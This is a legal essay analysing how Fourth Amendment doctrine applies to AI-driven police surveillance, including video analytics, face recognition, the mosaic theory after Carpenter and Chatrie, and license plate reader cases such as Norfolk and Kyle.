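In *State v. McKelvey* (2024), Alaska's highest court held that the state constitution requires officers to have a warrant before they use an aircraft and a zoom lens to look into the curtilage. State troopers with a tip about marijuana had flown over a wooded property near Fairbanks, photographed a greenhouse beside the home through a zoom lens, and used the photographs to get a warrant. The court required a warrant for the flight itself even though small planes are common in Alaska and anyone could buy the camera. It reasoned that the possibility of a passenger glimpsing the yard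 by chance does not make it reasonable for police to study it from the air with powerful optics. Powell had made much the same objection in his *Ciraolo* dissent. The ruling binds only Alaska's officials, but it shows that a court can do without the "general public use" condition.

Drones make the problem more pressing because they are cheap and fly low. In *Long Lake Township v. Maxon* (2024), a Michigan township had hired a drone operator to photograph a family's land for evidence of stored junk cars. Michigan's highest court held that the family could not have the photographs suppressed in a civil zoning case even if the flights were a search, and it did not decide whether they were.

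### From footage to searchable records

Video analytics software turns footage into records that police can search, whereas a zoom lens gives a person a better look. The software picks out the objects in each frame, labels them as a man, a red shirt or a white van, and stores the labels with the time and place. An officer can then search for everyone in a red shirt who passed a certain corner on Tuesday, and trace one person's earlier movements through the city.

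Ferguson studies how police use this software in Real-Time Crime Centers, control rooms that bring together cameras and other sensors. Chicago has linked more than 32,000 cameras. When the actor Jussie Smollett reported that two masked men had attacked him there, no camera had caught the incident, but police traced the suspects' movements back to their starting point, identified them, and learned that Smollett had paid them to stage the attack. Officers can also use the software to monitor live footage, or have it alert them to something unusual, such as a truck on a riverbank where people dump waste.

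Ferguson argues that the usual reasons for letting police watch people in public do not fit these systems. A man who walks down Main Street knows that others can see him, but he has not knowingly agreed to let an algorithm classify him, compare him with earlier footage and keep the results for months. The older cases also used a human observer as their standard, and no human could do this. A camera in a public place can also record intimate facts, such as who goes into a chemotherapy center.

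He then argues, mainly from the Supreme Court's decisions on location tracking, that citywide video analytics is always a search. He thinks this is true even when an officer is only watching the screen, because the software is cataloging everyone in the background. Police could not solve the problem with a warrant, since the system has to record people before anyone suspects them. He accepts that police might have to stop using the system.

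Ferguson's argument is stronger against keeping and comparing footage than against labeling it, because no officer could have remembered every bicycle in Chicago for the past month. He describes object recognition as a search through a collection of stored pictures. But a trained neural network, the usual software for this task, labels a bicycle by applying numerical weights produced in training, without going back to its training pictures. This is closer to how an officer recognizes a bicycle than Ferguson allows.

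Courts may also hesitate to ban the software outright. The Supreme Court said in *Carpenter* that it was not calling conventional security cameras into question, and lower courts have mostly allowed them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) describes the case law on AI surveillance as still at an early stage. It cites a federal appeals court that rejected a challenge to pole-camera footage but left open whether the result would change if police combined such cameras with face recognition or AI.

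### Recognizing faces

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a set of measurements and compares them with those of stored faces. It returns the closest matches, which may not include the right person.

Supporters of unrestricted use can cite *United States v. Dionisio* (1973), a case about voice recordings in which the Supreme Court remarked that nobody can reasonably expect that "his face will be a mystery to the world." This is true of Judith Kemp, the music teacher with Parkinson's disease, whose face anyone in Dayton may see. But most people who pass her don't know her name and can't learn it by looking at her. The police can't simply make her tell them either, because *Brown v. Texas* (1979) held that officers may not stop someone and demand identification without reasonable suspicion. *Brown* protects people from being stopped, so it does not make a silent scan a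 search, but it does illustrate that seeing a person's face is different from knowing her name.

The second premise therefore covers a machine that records Kemp's face as she walks by, but it does not obviously cover one that compares her face with those of millions of strangers, because no bystander could do that. An officer with a book of mugshots could make a few such comparisons, and courts will have to decide whether the difference in scale matters.

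US immigration officers already make such comparisons on the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer photographs someone, and the app searches several government databases. *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (Bloomberg News, 2026) reports that these databases contain more than 1.2 billion face images and that officers have used the technology on protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes the technology as integral to an enforcement campaign in Minnesota that led to 4,000 arrests, by the city of Minneapolis's estimate.

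Illinois and Chicago sued in January 2026, alleging that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used the app more than 100,000 times. Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere* also discusses an internal government document stating that people cannot refuse a scan and that the government will keep the scans, even those of citizens, for 15 years. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, says that it strictly limits access to the data and how long it keeps them.

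ICE planned to extend face scanning to potentially more than a thousand other agencies, Cox (2026) reported in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces to Verify*. Some local police already had access by June, according to Anderson's (2026) *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*. An app designed for local officers reportedly gave them little information about the person scanned and displayed instructions either to let the person go or to contact ICE, according to the advocacy group Just Futures Law (2026).

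EPIC (2025) and allied groups objected in a letter that ICE lets officers treat a match from the app as definitive. Customs and Border Protection, which developed the app, checks identity documents when there is a problem with a match. The groups added that the scans would be just as disturbing if they were always accurate.

Recent lawsuits challenge arrests that followed unreliable face matches. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for check fraud. Osorio accuses the detective of relying solely on a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI," according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).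 ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026) describes a similar suit in Florida by Robert Dillon, whom police arrested on suspicion of trying to lure a child in a city more than 300 miles from his home.

In *Ohio v. Tolbert*, Cleveland police got a warrant to search a murder suspect's home without telling the judge that they had identified him through face recognition. The trial judge suppressed what they found, and prosecutors appealed, as ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio Files Amicus Brief Raising Concerns* explains. The software came from Clearview AI, whose search results carry a warning that they cannot reliably identify anyone. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026) summarizes a brief filed in April 2026, which adds that the detective had been told to treat the result only as a lead.

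These cases concern probable cause, which governs what police may do with a match, and do not establish whether producing the match was a search. The distinction will matter more as the software improves, because a highly reliable match would address much of the judges' concern but not the objection to being identified at all.

### A scan that nobody sees

A camera might check ten thousand faces against a list of wanted people and alert an officer to one. If a search requires a human observer, the police have not searched the other 9,999 people.

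The Supreme Court has given this view some support. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), which also involved a beeper, it wrote that it had never treated "potential, as opposed to actual, invasions of privacy" as searches, and Burger repeated the remark in *Dow Chemical*. Nobody learns anything if a machine immediately discards what it scans, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in *Searches and Seizures in a Digital World* (2005) that police search computer data only when they expose it to human observation.

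Stevens saw it differently in *Karo*, remarking that a bathtub is less private when the plumber is in the room, even if his back is turned. Scalia later quoted this against him in *Kyllo*. Ferguson adds that police should not escape the Fourth Amendment by programming an intrusion in advance. If police software automatically broke into his wireless network and read his notes, that would still be a search. He also imagines police setting their cameras to report every appearance of a Supreme Court justice's car.

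Ferguson concedes that an alert about movement in an empty park reveals much less than tracking someone across a city. The hard question for him is whether courts should consider only the alert or the whole system, which has to watch everyone to produce it. He thinks the Court considered the whole system in *Carpenter*. What happens to the other scans seems to matter more than whether an officer was watching. If the system deletes the 9,999 faces at once, those people have lost very little, but if it stores them, an officer can look them up at any time.

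The drug-dog cases offer a different reason for exempting some automated scans. In *United States v. Place* (1983), federal agents held an airline passenger's luggage for ninety minutes so that a dog could smell it. The Supreme Court ruled against the agents because they had kept the bags too long. But it said the sniff itself was not a search, because it disclosed only whether the bags contained narcotics and did not require anyone to open them. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), one state trooper walked a dog around a car while another wrote the driver a warning for speeding. The dog signaled at the trunk, where the troopers found marijuana. The Court held that a sniff that reveals only contraband infringes no legitimate privacy interest, because nobody has a right to possess contraband. It distinguished Kyllo's case because a thermal imager can also reveal lawful activities, such as taking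 a bath.

Justice David Souter dissented in *Caballes* because dogs make mistakes, and a false alert leads officers to open an innocent driver's trunk. His objection applies equally to software. The exemption also depends on location, since the detective in *Jardines* conducted a search by taking his dog onto a porch.

An AI system that revealed only contraband would have a good claim to the same exemption as a drug-sniffing dog. Stevens said in *Kyllo* that equipment which identifies only illegal activity should be treated the same way. Software that checks files against known images of child sexual abuse comes fairly close to meeting that condition. But a camera that detects guns will also pick out people carrying them legally, and a face match reveals a person's name and whereabouts whether or not they have done anything wrong. Unlike a dog trained to find only narcotics, stored footage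 also lets police search later for other things.

If Dayton installed cameras that analyzed how people walk to look for weapons hidden under coats, the software might well flag Kemp, because her right arm does not swing. She has no weapon, and the alert would draw an officer's attention to a symptom of the illness she has kept from her employer.

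## Whether many lawful observations can add up to a search

The argument's third premise is that anyone who may observe something once may record it and combine it with other observations without limit. An officer who sees Judith Kemp's car outside a medical building may certainly write that down, and may remember it when he sees the car there again a week later. The premise extends this freedom to keeping a record of every trip by every driver in Dayton.

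The opposing view is the mosaic theory, which holds that observations can together be a search even if none of them is a search individually. The name comes from national security cases in which government lawyers argued for keeping harmless-looking documents secret because an adversary could piece them together. Courts developed the Fourth Amendment version in cases about tracking people's movements.

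### From a beeper to a month of GPS

The series starts with the Supreme Court's *United States v. Knotts* (1983). Minnesota officers suspected Armstrong, a customer of a chemical seller, of buying chloroform to make illegal drugs. With the seller's help, they hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a container that Armstrong then bought. They followed the car carrying it for about 100 miles, by eye and by radio signal, and the beeper alone led them to Knotts's secluded cabin in Wisconsin. The Court held that this was not a search. It reasoned that anyone who drives on public roads shows his route and destination to whoever wants to look.

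Knotts had warned that a ruling against him would allow round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen without a judge's knowledge. The Court replied that if such "dragnet-type" practices ever appeared, it could decide then whether different principles applied.

Twenty-seven years later, in *USA v. Lawrence Maynard* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, thought that time had come. The case concerned Maynard's co-defendant Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner whom police suspected of running a cocaine business. Officers had attached a GPS tracker to his Jeep and followed it 24 hours a day for 28 days. Their warrant covered only the District of Columbia, and it had expired by the time they installed the tracker in Maryland.

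The government argued that Jones had exposed all his movements to the public, since police could lawfully have followed him everywhere. The court thought this was the wrong test and asked instead what a reasonable person expects others actually to do, as the Supreme Court had in *Bond v. United States* (2000). The bus passenger in that case expected people to handle his bag but not to squeeze it to find out what was inside. A stranger might well see Jones drive to the shops, but the court considered the chance that any stranger would watch every trip for a month "essentially nil."

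The court then held that exposing each trip did not amount to exposing all of them, because a month of trips reveals things that no single trip does. One visit to a gynecologist reveals little about a woman, but a visit to a baby supply store a few weeks later suggests that she is pregnant. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in 1989, when it held that people have a privacy interest in their FBI rap sheets even if each entry is public, although that case concerned a freedom-of-information statute. The prosecutors in Jones's case had themselves relied on the pattern of his trips, telling the jury to watch it develop "over and over again."

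The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Introduces “Mosaic Theory” Of Fourth Amendment* noted on the day of the decision that all three federal appeals courts that had already considered GPS tracking had held that it was not a search. The D.C. Circuit left open whether prolonged surveillance by human eyes would be a search. It doubted that the question would arise often, because following someone for a week takes several officers, whereas another week of GPS tracking costs almost nothing.

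In *U.S. v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court also ruled for Jones, but for a different reason. The majority relied on the officers' physical intrusion on the Jeep and did not decide whether the length of the tracking mattered. Five justices, however, accepted in two separate opinions that long-term GPS monitoring intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for four of them that four weeks was surely too long. Justice Sonia Sotomayor added that even short-term monitoring can reveal a great deal.

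### Phones and a surveillance plane

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court considered records that phone companies already held. A phone leaves a time-stamped record whenever it connects to a nearby cell tower. FBI agents investigating store robberies obtained Timothy Carpenter's records without a warrant. One company gave them 127 days of records, and they ordered seven days from another. The Court held, 5–4, that obtaining seven days of this information was a search, and left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would be.

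Chief Justice John Roberts, drawing on the two separate opinions in *Jones*, wrote that people reasonably expect nobody to catalog "the whole of their physical movements," because until recently nobody could. He thought phone records were worse than a GPS tracker because a phone goes into homes and doctors' offices, where a car cannot. The records also already exist for nearly everyone, so police can choose a suspect today and find out where he was last year.

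The Baltimore surveillance-plane case, *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), is especially important for AI because everything the police recorded was outdoors and visible from public airspace. During a six-month trial in 2020, a contractor's planes photographed about 90% of the city once a second, for up to twelve hours a day. Each person appeared as a single pixel, which analysts could follow backward or forward from a crime scene. They could then compare its path with street-camera footage and plate-reader records. The contractor kept the images for 45 days.

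The federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas held, 8–7, that using these images was a search. The city pointed out that nobody could recognize a person from a pixel, and that the planes did not fly at night, so analysts lost track of everyone each evening. The majority answered that police could work out whom a pixel represented from where it was at the start and end of each day, since most people sleep at home. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, dissenting, thought the program followed people only for short stretches, and that the majority was taking a useful tool away from a city with more than 300 murders a year.

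The Baltimore majority relied on the same features of the surveillance that had concerned Roberts, even though the case involved no phone records tracking people's movements indoors. That makes the ruling one of the clearest against the third premise, but it binds only one region and the majority prevailed by a single vote.

### The sum of zeros

The best-known objection to the mosaic theory comes from Chief Judge David Sentelle, who dissented, joined by three colleagues, when the full D.C. Circuit denied the government's request to rehear *United States of America v. Antoine Jones* (2010). Under *Knotts*, he wrote, a driver's expectation of privacy in any one movement on the highway is zero, and the sum of "an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero." He accepted that a month of movements may reveal more than the individual trips do, but could not see why that affected how much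 privacy Jones was entitled to expect.

The objection can be tested on the simpler problem of how much information it takes to single out one person in the United States. Computer scientists measure information in bits. One bit halves the number of candidates, like the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits them evenly. Halving a population of 340 million about 28 times leaves one person, so singling someone out takes about 28 bits.

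A person's sex provides about one bit of information. There are roughly 29,200 possible birth dates in an eighty-year span and roughly 33,000 postal areas, so birth date and postal area each provide about 15 bits if people are spread evenly. Together, the three facts provide about 31 bits, slightly more than needed to identify one person.

| What someone knows about a woman | Bits so far | Other people who still match, on average |
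|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 340 million |
| Her sex | 1 | 170 million |
| Her sex and birth date | about 16 | about 5,800 |
| Her sex, birth date and postal code | about 31 | about 0.18 |

The final figure comes from dividing 340 million people among about 1.9 billion possible combinations (2 × 29,200 × 33,000). A woman would share all three facts with 0.18 other people on average, and there would be about an 84% chance that nobody else shared them.

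None of these facts identifies her on its own. Her postal code leaves about 10,000 people and her birth date about 12,000. The three together usually lead to one person because each removes most of the remaining candidates, though this becomes obvious only when almost nobody is left. So none of them is really one of Sentelle's zeros, even if each looks like one when a fact's value is measured by its power to identify someone by itself.

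Real populations are uneven, which on the whole makes people harder to single out. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) that postal area, sex and birth date probably identified 87% of Americans, using 1990 census data. Philippe Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (2006) found about 61% with the 1990 census and 63% with the 2000 census. A figure below 84% is to be expected mainly because many people live in crowded postal areas. In an area with 100,000 residents, a person would share her sex and birth date with about 1.7 neighbors and have an 18% chance of being unique. In a rural area with 1,000 residents, the chance would be 98%. Age matters too. A woman of ninety-seven is easy to single out almost anywhere, but a student in a college town is harder to single out because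 so many residents are close to her age.

Even the lower estimates suggest that a pseudonym may not protect someone's identity. If "latefrost" thanked the gardening forum for birthday wishes on turning fifty-four, and mentioned her husband and her part of Dayton at other times, she may have revealed most of the 28 bits without posting anything she considered identifying.

Places and times narrow the candidates even faster. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013) analyzed fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people in a European country. The records gave each phone's location only to the nearest antenna and the nearest hour, but four randomly chosen points were enough to single out 95% of the people. Under the relationship the study found, making the records ten times coarser would reduce the share of unique people by only about a fifth. To put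 a name to a trace, someone would still need to know from another source where the person had been on those four occasions, but a few dated photographs might well provide that.

The arithmetic refutes Sentelle's comparison, but he could still say that the law gives people no claim to privacy in any public movement, however much the movements reveal together. The D.C. Circuit's point about likelihood answers this objection better. Suppose a particular stranger has an even chance of noticing Jones's Jeep on any given day. If the days are independent, the chance that the stranger notices it on all 28 is about one in 268 million. Jones could therefore sensibly expect to be seen on any one day and also expect that nobody would see him on all of them. This difference matters because the *Katz* test depends on what people can reasonably expect.

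Sentelle replied that movements remain public even if no one person sees them all. Each movement does remain public, but in *Riley*, the helicopter case, five justices thought it mattered how often the public actually looked from a given height, not only whether someone could. If so, it should also matter whether anyone watches a person's movements for a month.

Sentelle was more persuasive when he wrote that he could see no difference between a month of GPS tracking and a month of visual surveillance. The D.C. Circuit had tried to distinguish the two, and when it denied rehearing, three of its judges repeated that they had not decided about visual surveillance. But if the harm lies in the full picture of a person's movements, it is hard to see why it should matter whether a satellite or a team of detectives gathered the information. Supporters of the mosaic theory should probably accept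 that following someone in person for long enough could be a search too.

### Where the line falls and how the clock resets

The practical objections are harder to answer. *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) urged the Supreme Court to reject the mosaic theory, arguing that fifteen years of experience had shown that courts cannot apply it coherently. Nobody knows how much surveillance amounts to a search. If collecting a week of records is a search, police could ask for six days and 23 hours. They could then repeat the request, and nobody can say how long they would have to wait first.

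Kerr thinks a deeper problem is that how much a new fact reveals always depends on what the observer already knows. Kemp's six weekday mornings near the medical building mean little to an officer who knows nothing else about her, but a great deal to one who has noticed her handwriting. Under the mosaic theory, the same six records might count as a search by the second officer but not by the first. Kerr argues that courts that have tried to apply the theory have ended up looking back at the whole record and deciding whether it feels like a search, which doesn't help an officer who has to know beforehand whether to get a warrant.

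Bellovin, Hutchins, Jebara and colleagues tried to find a less arbitrary line in *When Enough Is Enough* (2014). They proposed measuring how accurately machine learning software, which makes predictions from patterns in data, can infer private facts from different amounts of data, and requiring a warrant once its accuracy passes a chosen level. In experiments they described, accuracy sometimes rose suddenly. Software became much better at identifying a person's partner after about five days of phone data, and its ability to predict ethnicity jumped after about five weeks and again after twenty-eight weeks.

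These results show that the length of surveillance makes a measurable difference, which answers the complaint that four weeks is no different in kind from four hours. But they do not establish a single cutoff, because the jump comes at a different point for each private fact. Any cutoff would also move as software improved. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that courts allow for foreseeable improvements, but a police officer can hardly be expected to know what next year's model could infer from this week's records.

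The Supreme Court sometimes sets a specific number that the Constitution does not mention. In *Maryland v. Shatzer* (2010), it held that when a suspect asks for a lawyer and police release him from questioning, they must wait fourteen days before questioning him again. A court could likewise set both a time limit on surveillance and a waiting period. Kerr's objection therefore shows that any limit on duration would be somewhat arbitrary, but courts could still set one. His point about what the observer already knows is more damaging, because no limit on the number of days would resolve it.

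### Two hours of location data

The Court returned to the subject on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. In 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000, and a camera showed him apparently talking on a phone. Police had no suspect and obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify the phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. At the time, Google kept a record called Location History for users who had turned it on, which gave their position about every two minutes to within about twenty meters.

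Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union in the hour around the robbery. Police then obtained two hours of location data for nine of them, including movements outside that radius, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The Court held, 6–3, that acquiring his location data was a search. It left the lower court to decide whether the warrant had made the search reasonable.

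The government argued that two hours was too short to count as a search, since *Carpenter* had involved a week. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, gave several answers, including that even a short record can show that someone visited a psychiatrist or a criminal defense attorney, or attended a political rally.

Kagan wrote that the Fourth Amendment protects whatever it covers regardless of how much the government learns or how revealing the information is. She pointed out that the recordings in *Katz* totaled only 18 minutes.

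In a footnote, Kagan asked whether, if obtaining six hours of records were not a search, an officer could request records from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. She also asked whether state and federal investigators would each get their own six hours.

She also thought time limits offered little protection when police could choose their hours from "an all-encompassing database." An officer who decides in advance to follow someone for two hours will probably see nothing of interest. An officer who can look back over months and pick the right two hours has much more power, even though he obtains the same amount of data.

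### Two ways to read the decision

Some lawyers think the Court has abandoned the mosaic theory. Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the decision may be the theory's "practical end," because if two hours of location data is enough for a search, courts no longer have to ask how much is too much. The opinion offers good support for this view, since Kagan raised much the same objections as Kerr and wrote that whether something is a search cannot depend on what it turns up. But Kerr had wanted the Court to leave both long and short periods of Chatrie's data unprotected, and it protected both. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, he called the result surprising and expansive, and said people may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on their phones than in what they do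 at home.

On the other reading, the Court kept the mosaic theory's main idea, that the danger comes from accumulation, since a database that recorded only one random hour of each person's year would be of little use for surveillance. But under this reading, courts should look at how much the police could retrieve rather than how much they did retrieve in one case. This avoids the problem of setting a time limit, because splitting a request into six-hour pieces does not shrink the database.

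The second reading fits the opinion better, because it explains why Kagan spent so much time on what Google had stored. The sentence about quantity concerns cases where the Fourth Amendment already applies. She took it from *Kyllo*, where the government had measured heat from a home, and a home is protected however little an officer learns about it. The sentence does not settle whether many unprotected observations can become protected. The second reading would also require courts to decide how much a database must cover before it is all-encompassing. One camera outside a bank plainly falls short and a record of every phone's movements qualifies, but most police databases lie somewhere between.

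In *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision*, published on Dorf on Law, the legal scholar Matthew Tokson supports the decision but criticizes its treatment of duration. He agrees that duration should not matter when police can search backward through a person's whole life, but he thinks it must matter in other cases. An officer may photograph a house from the pavement, but filming the same house for a year with a hidden camera on a utility pole may well be a search. If duration never matters, a court has to treat the two alike.

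Tokson is right, and his example shows that the passage could harm the people it seems to protect. Courts are unlikely to hold that a single photograph of a street is a search, so a judge who took the passage literally would have to conclude that a year of filming isn't one either. Ignoring quantity protects people against even a brief request for their phone records, but it could leave them with no protection against prolonged surveillance of things anyone can see.

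### Property and the dissents

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have reached it through property law. The Fourth Amendment protects a person's "effects," which in his view include most kinds of personal property. Google's terms called Location History the user's information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. Virginia law also treats computer data as property. Gorsuch concluded that the records were Chatrie's effects even though Google stored them, much as a car still belongs to its owner after he hands the keys to a valet. *Judicial Conservatives Mostly AWOL in Chatrie* (Harper, 2026) mainly criticizes the other conservative justices for not doing more to improve the law.

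This approach avoids having to add up observations or set time limits, but it offers little to someone whom others have recorded in public. Kemp has no account with the company that runs a license plate reader, and she cannot edit or delete its records. Under Gorsuch's test, she would have trouble claiming those records as hers. She has a better claim to her own posts and photographs, but she put those where anyone could look at them.

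Gorsuch also asked why following Chatrie digitally for two hours invaded his privacy when an officer could have tailed him for just as long. The majority's best answer is that no officer could have tailed him, because the police did not know he existed until weeks after the robbery.

Alito dissented, joined in part by Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett. He had written in *Jones* that four weeks of tracking was too long, and he thought two hours was clearly short enough. He compared the police request to asking a proofreader whether a man's unpublished memoir placed him at the scene of a robbery. Even if the man owned the memoir, he would not own the fact that he had been there. Alito also thought the majority had created its own line-drawing problem. Bank records, shopping histories and payment apps can reveal as much as a map of someone's movements, and the Court had not explained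 why police still need no warrant for bank records.

His last point is strong. If privacy depends on how much a collection reveals, location cannot be the only kind of information that matters, and the majority gave no principle for stopping at location. In a short separate dissent, Barrett said that she did not object to *Carpenter* but that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements.

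Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority. In 2010, as a judge on the D.C. Circuit, he was one of the three who joined Sentelle's dissent, and he wrote separately to share its concern about what he called a "novel aggregation approach." He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought that *Chatrie* did not depend on aggregation, which would support the first reading.

### What remains open for data gathered in public

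Writing for the Court, Kagan gave two reasons why *Knotts*, in which police had used a beeper to track a car for hours, did not decide the case for the government. The beeper was rudimentary, and the Court had said at the time that more powerful tracking might be different. The surveillance had also stayed on public roads, where a car is always "in plain view," whereas a phone goes into private homes. She used that phrase in its everyday sense, not to invoke the doctrine about seizing evidence.

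These reasons lead to different results for an AI system that collects only what is visible in public. The first suggests that *Knotts* does not protect such a system, because it is far more powerful than a beeper, but the second suggests that *Knotts* does, because everything the system collects was in plain view. The Court did not have to choose between them, because Location History was far more powerful than a beeper and was not limited to what was in plain view. Chatrie's circle had included a church, and the wider data showed people traveling to homes, a school and a hospital.

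Commentators disagree about how far the decision reaches. In TeachPrivacy (2026), the privacy scholar Daniel Solove reads it to mean that surveillance in public does not eliminate a reasonable expectation of privacy. Tokson expects it to help people who walk on pavements constantly monitored by face recognition cameras, since they have no more real choice about being there than phone users have about using apps. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the decision narrow and incremental, and notes that it does not address data the government buys. The narrower view is closer to what the Court decided, though Solove and Tokson may be right about where the Court is heading.

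The Supreme Court has never held that police conduct a search by collecting only what people expose in public, without touching their property. It has also never held that police may collect such information for as long as they like, and it expressly put off that question in *Knotts*. Five justices said in *Jones* that a month of GPS tracking on public roads would violate a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the Court relied on their view in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. But those two cases concerned phones, which people carry indoors. *Chatrie* therefore gives lower courts no clear guidance on whether public visibility or the size of the database matters more when police use street cameras and plate readers.

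The third premise is therefore too broad, since "without limit" is wrong for phone location records and unproven for everything else. A defensible version is that police may record what they see in public and combine some of it, up to a limit that the Supreme Court has not set. Even this version covers only movements, since none of these cases concerned a collection of posts, photographs and forum comments. A court could treat those as more exposed than a car journey, because the person chose to publish them, or as more revealing, because they contain her own words.

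Kemp's six mornings would test both readings of *Chatrie*. Each plate record shows a car on a public street, and six sightings over several months are far fewer than the police collected on Jones. But an officer would have found them by typing in her plate number, not by waiting outside the building on six mornings. He would also have received every other sighting the system had kept, including many from days when nobody had any reason to be interested in her.

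## How courts now treat license plate readers and fixed cameras

License plate readers come closest to testing the third premise directly. They record only what drivers show on public roads, without touching the car. But they let police compile sightings on a scale that no team of officers could match. So far, judges have nearly always ruled for the police, though often for reasons that give the premise little support.

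### From a passing car to a searchable record

A camera on a roadside pole photographs nearly every car that passes, day and night. AI software reads the plate and identifies the car's make, type and color, along with distinctive features such as roof racks and bumper stickers. The system stores all this with the time and place. Flock Safety, the leading supplier, usually keeps records for 30 days. Virginia cut the period to 21 days in 2025, while Marco Island, Florida, keeps its records for three years. Officers can download a record and keep it longer.

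Flock's customers, many of them private, can let one another search their cameras. In *United States v. Sturdivant* (2025), a robbery case, the federal trial court in Cleveland counted 1,636 Flock cameras in the surrounding county, only 667 of them associated with police agencies.

An officer can search the database for a full or partial plate number, or for every car that passed one camera during a certain hour. He can also put a plate on a "hotlist" and receive an alert when a camera reads it. Some systems accept searches in ordinary words, such as CRS's example, "white F-150 with a ladder in the back."

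In *Sturdivant*, police investigating a series of armed robberies in December 2021 had gas station footage of a black Camaro with a temporary tag and a bumper sticker, but they could not read the plate. A federal analyst therefore searched two plate-reader networks by description, using queries such as "Black No Plates." One search returned a photo of a matching Camaro, taken about three hours after two of the robberies and within a fifteen-minute drive of them. The plate was legible in that photo and led police to Lawrence Sturdivant, who was on parole for robbery.

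### Which step is the search

Judge J. Philip Calabrese, who decided *Sturdivant*, said it was unclear which part of this process might be the search. If photographing and storing is the search, police would probably have to turn the cameras off, because no warrant could cover every driver in a city. If the query is the search, police could keep the cameras on but would need a warrant to look someone up, except in emergencies. Calabrese thought courts and police had adapted to similar rules "without too much difficulty."

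Reading a license plate is unlikely to be a search by itself. In *New York v. Class* (1986), the Supreme Court held that drivers cannot reasonably expect privacy in a vehicle identification number that the law requires them to keep visible. But if software didn't read the plates, an officer looking for Judith Kemp's car would have to go through the photographs one by one.

In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), Judge Mark Davis of the federal trial court in eastern Virginia treated collection and querying separately. Two drivers had sued Norfolk with the help of the Institute for Justice. Police had never looked up either driver, so Davis held that they could challenge only the collection of their data. The city argued that photographs nobody examines reveal nothing about anyone's movements. Davis thought the city would win if that approach was correct, but he also considered what the database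 could reveal if police queried it.

He was right to do so. Most people never find out that an officer has looked them up unless prosecutors charge them. If courts ignored what a stored collection makes possible, a city could record every journey its residents make, and an innocent driver would have no practical way to object.

Still, there is usually a stronger case for treating the query as the search than the photograph. In *Carpenter* and the Baltimore plane case, the courts found a search when police gained access to the records, and a photograph that nobody sees before the system deletes it does little harm. Courts also need not treat all queries alike. Asking which cars passed a bank in the ten minutes after a robbery is much less intrusive than asking for a month of one woman's journeys.

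### "Not today" in Norfolk

Norfolk has 176 Flock cameras in 75 clusters, mostly at busy intersections, in commercial areas and near highway ramps. Over four and a half months in early 2025, they photographed one plaintiff's car about 475 times and the other's about 325 times. In January 2026, Judge Davis held that the city had not conducted a search. He accepted that plate readers could become too intrusive at some point, but concluded that Norfolk's had not yet done so.

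The drivers have appealed. Their case goes to the federal appeals court that ruled against Baltimore's planes by a single vote.

### A California plate in Tulsa

Judge Sara Hill of the federal trial court in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ruled against the police in *United States v. Kyle* on October 1, 2026. A reader on Deputy Freddie Alaniz's patrol car had picked up a California plate. Alaniz looked up the plate in Flock, typing "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons. Hill found that he knew only that the plate came from California at that point.

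The query returned more than fifty sightings of the car in several states over a month, showing that it had traveled from Oklahoma toward the California-Arizona border and back. Alaniz stopped the car after it changed lanes without signaling, and he questioned Melisa Kyle about her travels. He then searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine.

Hill held that looking up this history without a warrant was an unconstitutional search, and suppressed the evidence. Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) quotes her explanation that a friend might mention having seen you drive past the store last week, but nobody expects a stranger to produce "a detailed log of every place your vehicle has been" for the past 30 days. The D.C. Circuit had reasoned similarly about Antoine Jones's Jeep.

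*Kyle* does not bind other judges. Law professor Andrew Ferguson called it the first ruling that plate-reader searches sometimes require a warrant (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*). Flock expects a higher court to overturn the ruling.

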